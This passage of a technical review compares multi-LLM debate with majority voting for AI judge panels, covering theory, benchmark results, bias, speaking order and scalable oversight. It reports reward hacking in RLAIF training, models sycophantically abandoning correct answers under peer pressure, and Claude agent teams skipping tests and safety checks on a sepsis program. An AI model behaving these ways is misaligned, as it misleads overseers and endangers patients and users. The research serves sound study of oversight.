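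On HH-RLHF, the only judging task in the set, some debates scored slightly above the vote. The best debate with Qwen scored 50.7 per cent, against 48.7 for the vote, and the best with Llama scored 54.0, against 49.7. With 300 pairs, a score near one half has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so most of these differences could easily be chance. Three copies of GPT-4 did a little better at the task, but their vote, at 56.1 per cent, scored above their debates, which ranged from 54.6 to 55.8.

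The measured accuracies only partly support the martingale. Choi and colleagues plotted the copies' mean accuracy from round 1 to round 5 and found nearly flat lines on most benchmarks, but on formal logic the mean for Qwen fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent. The plot also starts after the first exchange, so it leaves out the largest change. A Qwen copy working alone got 81.4 per cent of the arithmetic questions right, whereas the five copies averaged 54.0 per cent in round 1. A martingale would not produce that drop.

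One of the paper's checks helps explain why earlier studies found that debate beat voting. The program that extracts the final answer from each response can miss a correct one. With an extraction method from earlier work, debate scored 75.3 per cent on GSM8K and the vote scored 67.0 per cent. When Choi and colleagues made every copy write its final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0 per cent and debate scored 88.7 per cent.

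To see what debate could achieve if copies never abandoned a correct answer, the team ran an "oracle" version that locked in each copy's answer once it was right. After five rounds in which every copy read all the others, Qwen's average accuracy rose from about 71 to 82.9 per cent, well above the vote. On HH-RLHF it reached 59.7 per cent, and 66.0 per cent when each copy read only some of the others. This method can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key. It also exaggerates what good arguments could do, since a copy that changes its answer at random will sometimes land on the right one, which is then locked in.

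Two practical versions used the majority's answer instead of the answer key. In one, a copy kept its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, each copy adopted the majority's answer with 30 per cent probability. Both raised average accuracy after two rounds to about 76 per cent, just under the 76.9 per cent that the vote had achieved without debate.

### Debate as weighing arguments

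Hu and colleagues build on a different framework, from Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), in which a "latent concept", or interpretation of the task, guides a judge's response. For the chatbot's reply that sunlight needs "about eight minutes" to reach the Earth, one concept is that the user wants a rough figure, and another is that the user wants the exact time. The true concept is the one that generated both the task and its correct verdict.

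A judge cannot observe the concept, but it can infer it from the task and from what its peers write. If x is the task, θ a concept and z_1 to z_n the peers' responses, the judge's updated belief in θ is

P(θ | x, z_1, …, z_n) ∝ P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z_1 | θ) × … × P(z_n | θ)

Suppose a judge initially finds the true and false concepts equally plausible. One peer writes a careful argument for "correct" that is eight times as likely under the true concept as under the false one. Two other peers answer "incorrect" with brief reasons, each twice as likely under the false concept as under the true one. The odds in favour of the true concept become 8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2, so the judge sides with the first peer. A majority vote of the three peers would have given the wrong verdict.

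Hu and colleagues make six assumptions:

- Once the concept is fixed, a judge's next response depends only on that concept and the judge's own abilities.
- Every judge is more likely to return the right verdict under the true concept than under any other.
- The task is more likely to arise under the true concept than under any other.
- Every judge gives every concept at least some initial probability.
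- Given the concept, the judges' responses are independent of one another.
- At least one of the initial responses is more likely under the true concept than under any other.

The response described in the last assumption is the "seed". From the first five assumptions, Hu and colleagues derive that a round with a seed leads to higher expected accuracy in the next round than a round without one. They then add the last assumption and conclude that accuracy rises with every round and that the final verdict is more accurate than the initial majority vote.

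The second conclusion does not follow from these assumptions alone. A round with a seed may be better than a round without one and still lower the judges' accuracy. In the sunlight example, if each of the two mistaken arguments were three times as likely under the false concept, the odds for the truth would be 8/9, and the judge would lean towards the wrong verdict despite the seed. The proof also assumes that the initial vote is only slightly more accurate than the average judge. But if seven independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 87.4 per cent of the time, so discussion would have to raise the average judge's accuracy by more than 17 percentage points to beat that vote. The theorem shows how a debate can be more accurate than a vote, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

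### Hu and colleagues' experiments

In the experiments, seven samples of one model debated for up to ten rounds. On LLMBar and JudgeBench, the judges choose the better of two responses. On the BIG-Bench items, they decide whether a statement about sport is plausible, and on TruthfulQA they pick the one true answer out of three. Each cell gives the accuracy of the initial vote and then of the debate.

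| Model | LLMBar (%) | JudgeBench (%) | BIG-Bench (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.8 → 58.8 | 54.6 → 56.7 | 70.8 → 71.1 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.2 → 69.8 | 59.5 → 59.7 | 76.6 → 72.2 | 62.4 → 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.3 → 62.6 | 60.8 → 58.9 | 81.8 → 74.0 | 53.9 → 55.3 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 77.8 → 81.8 | 66.1 → 68.1 | 81.5 → 82.3 | 72.0 → 74.3 |

When two further datasets with images are included, debate was more accurate than the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, tied in one and less accurate in six. Debate improved the accuracy of Gemini-2.0-Flash, the strongest model, on all six datasets, by an average of 2.1 percentage points. Its largest gain was on LLMBar, from 77.75 per cent (± 2.35) to 81.83 (± 2.18). The largest change in the study was a drop in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on BIG-Bench, from 81.80 per cent (± 2.39) to 74.00 (± 2.72).

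Hu and colleagues call these margins standard errors, but their size matches 95 per cent confidence intervals. If they are confidence intervals, those for vote and debate overlap in every comparison except Llama on BIG-Bench. The margin on LLMBar may also be too narrow, since it corresponds to about 1,200 items and the dataset has 419, which would give each score a margin of about 4 points. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, particularly as both methods judged the same items, and Gemini's gains in all six comparisons are some evidence of one.

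The paper's explanation is that BIG-Bench is easy, so the judges mostly agree from the start and discussion adds little. That would explain a small gain or none, but not why Llama's seven debating samples did worse than one sample alone (78.7 per cent). The team also tried passing on only the five most varied responses after each round, as Estornell and Liu had recommended, but found no consistent improvement. They suggest that judging tasks offer too few possible verdicts and lines of reasoning for this to help.

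Discussion made the judges unanimous, whether or not they were right. On JudgeBench, the number of correct judges per item varied widely at first, but by round 2 it was concentrated at zero and seven. Such a panel's final agreement is therefore weak evidence that it is right. This pattern fits either theory, since beliefs can move to both extremes while their average rises, falls or stays the same.

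Because most changes happen early, Hu and colleagues designed a rule for stopping the debate. After each round, they count how many of the seven judges are right on each item and fit a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions to the counts. The mixture can represent one group of items that most judges get right and another that most get wrong. They compare the fitted distribution of judge accuracy with the previous round's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. The debate ends when this gap stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

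The adaptive rule ended debates after two to eight rounds instead of ten and lowered accuracy by at most 1.03 percentage points. With Gemini, it used four to eight rounds, but the simpler rule of stopping every debate after three would have saved more rounds and lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The adaptive rule also requires knowing which judges are right, so it cannot run directly on outputs without an answer key. A developer could use it on a labelled sample to choose a number of rounds and then apply that number to the rest.

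### Why the theorems disagree

The two models differ in what a peer's message contains. In Choi and colleagues' model, the message is only a vote, so a judge that reads "incorrect" adds one to its count for "incorrect" whatever reasons come with it. In Hu and colleagues' model, a message can carry any amount of evidence, so a sound argument from one judge can outweigh several unsupported verdicts. Their theorem also assumes that a correct line of reasoning is present from the start and that the other judges can recognise it.

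*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) argues that both theorems can be true because they describe different situations. Debate does not change accuracy on average when identical participants exchange information symmetrically. It improves accuracy when one response is more informative than the others and the participants give it more weight. Which situation applies to a panel of judges depends on how much the judges can explain, because a judge who sees only one-word verdicts from the others can only count them.

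When judges share errors, their arguments are not independent given the concept. Suppose five judges misread the same sentence, and each one's argument seems twice as likely under the false concept as under the true one. A reader who treats the arguments as independent multiplies them and gets odds of 32 to 1 for the false concept. But if all five arguments come from the same misreading, together they are worth little more than one argument, which gives odds of 2 to 1. Adding a correct argument with odds of 8 to 1 for the true concept should then give odds of about 4 to 1 for the true concept, but this reader gets 4 to 1 for the false one. The seed may also be missing, as it was on the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong.

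Estornell and Liu had already shown in the latent-concept model that debates among similar models, or models with similar responses, can converge on the majority opinion. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) describes how a shared misconception gets worse when each participant starts with a belief biased towards the wrong concept and its peers strengthen that bias in proportion to how many of them agree. The same equations can therefore predict that debate will correct errors in a varied panel and entrench them in a uniform one, as *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) also notes.

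Later papers change the counting model so that right answers have more influence than wrong ones. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), participants state their confidence, and their peers weight each vote by it. If confidence tends to be higher for correct answers, the expected belief in the right answer rises. In the example with numbers 7 and 3, if a right vote counts double and a wrong vote once, the judge's expected belief after one message is 0.7 × 9/12 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.716. If confidence is equally high for wrong answers, the expected belief doesn't change. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses training instead. A participant reads the debate, forms its own critique, and adds it to the counts. If training makes critiques favour the truth more than the participant already did, its accuracy rises in the early rounds.

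*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that evidence from checking raises a judge's belief in the right answer only if the share of the evidence supporting that answer exceeds the judge's current belief. Suppose a judge starts with 7 votes for the right verdict and 3 for the wrong one, then carries out a check worth ten votes, with 65 per cent of that weight going to the right verdict. Its belief in the right verdict falls from 0.7 to 13.5/20 = 0.675, even though most of the new evidence supported that verdict. Judges that are already accurate therefore need very good arguments from one another to become more accurate.

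Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also give an exact account of when a debate beats the initial vote:

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

V is the share of items that the vote gets right. H is the share that the vote gets wrong but at least one participant gets right, and N is the share that nobody gets right. The debate corrects a fraction R of the H items and a fraction I of the N items, and it changes a fraction L of the V items from right to wrong. Suppose the vote is right on 800 of 1,000 items, a minority is right on another 120, and nobody is right on the remaining 80. If the debate corrects 40 per cent of the 120 and 5 per cent of the 80, it gains 48 items and 4 items. If it also changes 5 per cent of the 800 from right to wrong, it loses 40, which leaves a net gain of 12. If that figure were 7 per cent, it would lose 56 and get 4 fewer items right than the vote.

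The equation holds whatever the participants do, so it can settle questions that the theorems cannot. A vote between two options can leave more errors for discussion to correct than a vote among many possible answers. With two options, all the wrong judges return the same verdict, so they outvote a correct minority that might have won if the wrong answers had been spread over several options. But that minority also faces a united opposition in discussion, and R will be low if the minority gives in.

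Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in small models answering questions. Debate did not improve on the vote for Qwen2.5-3B, but it consistently did for the newer Qwen3-4B. On eight sets of questions, four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8 per cent accuracy when they voted after the third round of debate, compared with 71.6 per cent for a vote of 20 samples. One set of 60 moral questions accounts for 2.5 points of that 3.2-point lead. Debate generally helped more where the initial vote more often missed a correct answer given by a minority.

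### When participants hold different evidence

In an ordinary judge panel, every judge reads the same material, so a message can offer a new argument but no new facts. The case for discussion is much stronger when the judges have different facts. Suppose three judges check a summary of a long report, each has read a different third of it, and only one has seen the page that contradicts the summary. A majority vote would accept the summary by two to one, but if the judge who saw the page quotes it, the other two have a good reason to change their verdicts. A minority veto would also reject the summary, but it would reject a good summary whenever one judge wrongly objected.

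Most research on unequal information uses advocate debate, where a separate judge decides. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their argument, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) restates, uses an analogy with computational complexity. A judge limited to quick calculations can only check short arguments. But if two ideal debaters oppose each other, each can direct the judge to the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge only has to check that step. In principle, the judge can then decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

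Real debaters are not ideal, and one of them may build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives new rules for advocate debate with worst-case guarantees against such arguments. The guarantees cover only "sufficiently stable" problems, the same class that an earlier, more complicated protocol covered.

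Early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a story, and debate helped judges more than consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues reported similar gains with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see everything. Debate gave smaller gains over consultancy there and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. The usual explanation is that in the hidden-text experiments, debaters helped mainly by quoting evidence the judge lacked.

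Debaters' greater skill can partly substitute for evidence hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and a critic agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge then labelled the solution "correct" or "incorrect". They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution unopposed. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, the average of its separate scores on correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. It made no difference for the other two.

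In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to tell whether these two conditions or the models' general ability explained the difference. Still, the conditions closely match Hu and colleagues' assumptions that somebody has a correct line of reasoning and that others can recognise it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed nothing.

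Results with weaker judges and visible evidence remain mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent; it started low because the experimenters had induced a false belief in about half of them. Without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). When several people judged the same debate, a weighted vote gave the highest accuracy, 65.3 per cent compared with 45.8 before the debate. Neither voting nor deliberation significantly improved accuracy for groups of model judges.

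On disputed factual claims, however, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that model judges with assigned personas were more accurate after a debate than human judges, at 78.5 per cent compared with 70.1 per cent.

Assigning sides can lower accuracy, because one debater has to make the best case for a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues tested an advocate debate with Gemini-2.0-Flash on five of their datasets. It scored below a single judge on four of them, including 73.9 per cent against 76.7 on LLMBar, and below the initial vote on all five. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced debate with a procedure in which two models look for the exact point where they disagree and examine the evidence for it. Non-expert judges then reached 62.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 49.2 after a standard debate.

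Advocate debate may be more useful for training a model than for judging a fixed set of outputs. A model in training can learn to write wrong solutions that its judge accepts, a form of reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, it became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones during training. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the trained model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic. The critic needed a 150-word limit, because in early runs without one it wrote longer and longer objections and persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution.

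## How errors and biases spread between judges that communicate

When a critic's mistaken argument leads a judge to reject a good solution, the critic's error has spread to the judge. In a debate panel, any judge can pass an error to any other, because every judge both writes and reads arguments. Discussion can also spread correct verdicts, so its effect depends on how often judges switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

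### The arithmetic of one round

Let p be the judges' average accuracy before a round of discussion, c the correction rate and s the subversion rate. Their average accuracy afterwards is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

The first term is the share of judges who start right and stay right, and the second is the share who start wrong and become right. With c = 0.30 and s = 0.05, accuracy that starts at 60 per cent rises to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 69 per cent. If it starts at 90 per cent, it falls to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 88.5 per cent. Accuracy stays the same if it starts at c/(c + s), which is 85.7 per cent here. Judges who are right 90 per cent of the time need a correction rate nine times their subversion rate to stay at 90 per cent.

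The formula tracks the average judge's accuracy, so discussion can raise that accuracy and still leave the panel less accurate than its first majority vote. If seven independent judges are each correct 60 per cent of the time, their majority is correct 71.0 per cent of the time, compared with the 69 per cent they would score after a discussion that made them unanimous.

Giving in to the majority is often sensible. Suppose three independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time on correct/incorrect verdicts. A judge whose two colleagues both disagree with it is right only 30 per cent of the time, so it should switch. If every judge copies the majority, c is 0.7² = 0.49 and s is 0.3² = 0.09. The formula then gives 78.4 per cent, the same accuracy as a majority vote. For discussion to improve on that, the judges' reasons have to produce better rates than copying does. Copying corrects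 fewer mistakes when judges share errors, because a mistaken judge's colleagues are then more likely to be mistaken too.

### How peers change the two rates

A model's rates depend on what its peers say. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both rates on multiple-choice questions. Four small open models answered 2,500 questions, read the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. The peers gave no reasons.

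When three peers chose the right answer and the other three chose three different wrong ones, the subversion rate was 15.6 per cent and the correction rate was 32.7 per cent. The subversion rate rose to 62.9 per cent when all six peers agreed on one wrong answer, while the correction rate rose only to 51.5 per cent when all six agreed on the right answer.

Wrong peers did more harm than right peers did good, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The mixed group already favoured the right answer by three votes to one, so unanimous right peers had less room to improve the result. The questions that a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. The averages also combine very different results across models. Qwen2.5-7B almost always followed a unanimous group, with a subversion rate of 95.5 per cent and a correction rate of 98.2 per cent, while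 the rates for Gemma-2-9B were 18.4 and 5.0 per cent.

Models also react to other opinions when they grade. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers from 1 to 5 twice, once blind and once with the statements of six peers who had discussed the question. On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the visible peers were all right and lower ones when they were all wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. These shifts mean that a judge's verdict after reading other opinions is partly a response to them, but they don't measure conformity, because the analysis doesn't check whether the rated answer agreed with the peers. Song and colleagues suggest that judges may drift towards a shared range when the opinions include scores.

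Ideally, a panel would keep the corrections and block the subversions. This is hard because, as Yibo Hu (2026) points out in *One Axis, No Brake*, a revision does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter has to identify which original answers were right. Hu tested whether the models' stated confidence, the probabilities they assigned to their answers, and their internal activations could do this. He scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A classifier that read the models' written reasons for changing their answers scored 0.46.

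Interventions tended to change the rates of harmful and beneficial revisions together. When Hu shifted a model's internal activations along the direction associated with being correct, both rates rose or fell together. Qu and colleagues asked models to reflect before settling on an answer, which made the models less willing to revise their answers at all.

A group's final consensus depends mostly on its members' initial answers. On TruthfulQA, Hu's groups reached the right consensus in 71 to 100 per cent of cases when most members started right, and in 0 to 32 per cent when most started wrong. Increasing the group from 6 members to 24 made no difference. These three papers share an author and rely heavily on the same four small models, and their simulated peers give answers without arguments. Stronger judges with good arguments might do better.

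### Accuracy before and after debate

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) let the models exchange full explanations. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and ran two rounds of debate on the answers to common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each result averages five samples of 100 questions. The cells below give the vote's accuracy before debate, then after it.

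| Group | CommonsenseQA (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
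| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. On average, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on CommonsenseQA and on MMLU, and rose by 0.3 on GSM8K, where a peer can check each step of a calculation. In groups with at least two copies of GPT-4o-mini, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points, about the size of the standard errors. Most of the large losses were in groups made up of the two weaker models.

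GPT-4o-mini working alone also did well, scoring 74.8 per cent on CommonsenseQA, 82.6 on MMLU and 93.2 on GSM8K. After debating, groups beat those scores in only 2 of the 30 cases, both on GSM8K and by at most 1.4 points.

Wynn and colleagues also found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When most answers start right, the formula predicts such an imbalance even if right and wrong answers change at the same rate. Most answers that started wrong stayed wrong. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other models shared it. Some models kept a right answer in the first round but gave it up in the second, and accuracy in many groups kept falling as the debate went on.

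To test whether sycophancy caused models to abandon right answers, the team told each model that it would earn 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that it should maximise its total. Models did not abandon significantly fewer right answers, and in many cases they abandoned more. The instruction may be a poor test of sycophancy, because a model trying only to answer correctly can still have good reason to follow two peers who disagree with it. Telling it to be correct also doesn't help it recognise which answer is correct.

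### Biases in debating judges

The best-known evidence on judging comes from Ma and colleagues, whose debates pair a judge with a critic. They used 480 pairs of chatbot responses from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 439 pairs from a dataset called CALM-Alignment. The judge scored both responses in each pair, and the higher score won. The team then changed the prompt in one of four ways and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same:

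- They swapped the order of the two responses (position bias).
- They made one response longer without improving it much (verbosity bias).
- They added a statement that most people preferred one response (bandwagon bias).
- They asked the models to reason through the task before judging, which they call chain-of-thought bias.

The fourth is an odd kind of bias, since a judge that thinks first and then changes its verdict may have improved it.

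The table shows the share of MT-Bench verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. PINE, in the last two rows, alters a model's attention so that the order of the responses cannot affect its verdict. The team applied PINE to Qwen1.5-32B and used the modified model as a critic.

| Judge | Critic | Before debate | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 |
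| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.642 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Itself | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Itself | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.744 | 0.765 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.814 | 0.765 | 0.775 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Itself | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.727 |
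| DeepSeek-V3 | Itself | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | PINE | 0.793 | 0.817 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | PINE | 0.814 | 0.802 | 0.821 |

With DeepSeek-V3 as critic, the first judge's consistency fell from 0.772 to 0.594 after one round, so swapping the order changed about 195 of the 480 verdicts, up from 109. With Llama-3.3-70B as critic, it fell only to 0.754. Excluding PINE, consistency fell in the first round for every pairing and bias on both datasets, by about 8 points on average. It changed little in later rounds.

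Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their design supports a weaker conclusion. Members of an ordinary debate panel are free to agree, whereas the critic in this study had instructions that favoured disagreement. If the judge was right at first, those instructions encouraged the critic to argue for the wrong response.

A consistency rate also cannot distinguish bias from instability. If the critic made the judge reverse its verdict at random, regardless of position, with probability f independently in each of the two debates, then exactly one of the two verdicts would reverse with probability 2f(1 − f), ignoring ties. Consistency would fall from 0.772 to 0.594 when f is about 0.21. Randomly reversing about one verdict in five would therefore produce the whole drop, even if the judge favoured the first response no more than before.

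Such instability is plausible, because the models in one of Qu and colleagues' conditions changed 25.3 per cent of their answers even though all six peers said only that they were unsure. A fair test would need to include a harmless change, such as rewording an instruction, to see how many verdicts change anyway. It would also record the direction of the changes, since position bias should move verdicts towards one place in the list and bandwagon bias should move them towards the response that most people supposedly prefer.

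The PINE results are some evidence that the critic's own bias matters. GPT-4o-mini became less consistent when it debated a copy of itself and more consistent when it debated PINE. A critic whose opinion doesn't depend on the order of the responses should push the judge towards the same response in both orders. But PINE ran on an older model, which may just have been less persuasive. Its benefit over a judge working alone was also small, and on CALM-Alignment, Llama-3.3-70B scored lower with PINE (0.788) than alone (0.823).

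Meta-judges lost much less consistency, averaging 1.4 points below a single judge across all settings. The version that selects an existing verdict and the version that writes its own did not differ significantly. Neither was significantly worse than a single judge when the order changed, but both became less consistent when the prompt mentioned a majority preference. Larger pools helped somewhat. With four judges' verdicts, the version that writes its own was slightly more consistent than a single judge when the order changed. Adding PINE to the pool did little, and the selecting meta-judge chose PINE's verdict less often than expected by chance.

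This suggests that a meta-judge is safer than a debate, but the two setups differed in their instructions as well as their design, because the meta-judge's sources were not told to contradict anyone. Consistency also doesn't show which design is more accurate, since a judge can return the same wrong verdict every time.

### Speaking order

In a discussion, a judge's influence can depend on when it speaks. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, studied debates in which ten copies of a model answer separately and then read all the answers in a list. When they used the answer key to move the right answers to the end of the list, accuracy on logic puzzles after one round rose from 41.2 to 64.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B and from 87.2 to 90.4 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. In a test on a few selected questions, they listed 40 responses supporting one side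 and found that adding about 20 opposing responses after them was enough to shift the outcome by 50 per cent.

Putting the correct answer last requires knowing which answer is correct, so Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the most common answer last. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to 50.0 per cent, still below the 54.0 per cent it reached with a plain vote of independent samples. GPT-4o-mini reached 89.2 per cent, compared with 82.4 per cent for its vote. Shuffling the order did not significantly change accuracy, but it does prevent the same participant from always being last.

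Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, found instead that the first speaker had the advantage. In their debates, two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model spoke in turn for four rounds and then voted. When the two sides started with different answers and one of those answers won, the stronger model's answer won 79.8 per cent of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8 per cent if it spoke last. Across ten combinations of models and four multiple-choice benchmarks, average accuracy was 68.8 per cent with the stronger model first and 66.4 per cent with it last. Both orders were more accurate than the stronger model alone, which averaged 62.3 per cent.

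The two results are compatible because the procedures differ. In the first study, the answers already exist, so their order only changes how a reader weighs them. In the second, later speakers read the first answer before writing their own, so an early opinion shapes everything that follows. ChatEval is exposed to this second effect because its judges take turns by default. Having judges give their first verdicts without seeing each other's avoids the effect in the opening round.

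Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce the harm of having the stronger model speak last by changing how agreeable it was. A prompt that made it less agreeable raised accuracy by 1.6 points, and one that made it more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points.

The first speaker's influence can fade during a debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral model debated political questions in all six speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three models' early statements leaned right when the Republican spoke first and left when the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, it made little difference whether the neutral model or one of the other two had spoken first.

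### Reduced checking in teams

Errors can also survive because nobody looks for them. People in a group tend to do less about a problem than each would do alone, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in teams of Claude models. Those teams were building software rather than judging outputs, so the finding applies to judge panels only by analogy.

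In one experiment, either a single model or a team of nine, with a manager dividing the work among eight programmers, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at a low average cost. This was impossible with the data provided, so the models had to choose between safety and low cost. The share of cases caught by the team's program was lower than the single model's by about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between the team and the single model was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points.

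Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to check the transcripts of the sepsis runs for three behaviours: testing the finished program, noticing that it endangered patients, and trying to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single models. Across models, the single model's advantage over teams was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 when the researchers compared runs that were alike in these behaviours. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, and it was weaker on the news task.

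Having the programmers review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better, and combining the lead with a written safety specification worked best.

A judge on a panel might likewise repeat another judge's statement that a calculation is right without redoing the calculation. The risk is probably smaller than in a software team, because every judge has the same job and sees the whole output. If panels do resemble software teams in this way, making one judge responsible for checking the calculation would help more than asking all the judges to criticise one another.

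### Errors in an independent ensemble

In an independent ensemble, c and s are both zero. If a judge misreads the output, the mistake can affect only its own vote. Speaking order has no effect, and a judge cannot skip a check because another judge reports having done it. But judges also cannot correct each other, so an error that most of them share goes unchallenged.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected items on which a grading model called Jev was confidently wrong and gave them to three language models from different companies. On 82 of the 83 items, the median of their three verdicts was the same wrong answer as Jev's. Faulty labels may explain some of these cases, but voting offered almost no protection on these items.

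A vote can also reject a rare correct answer in favour of a common wrong one, as *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) notes for answering tasks, and discussion often fails to correct this. In Hu's groups, the majority overruled a correct minority in 71 to 100 per cent of qualifying cases, though only about 5 to 21 cases qualified. A model abandoned a right answer about 2.2 times as often when its peers unanimously backed a wrong one as when they were split.

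## Sycophancy toward other judges and toward the text being judged

A judge that abandons a correct verdict because its peers disagree may be showing sycophancy, which means agreeing for reasons other than the evidence. Keeping judges apart prevents them from deferring to one another, but they can still defer to whoever asked for the evaluation or to the output they are evaluating.

### Three sources of pressure

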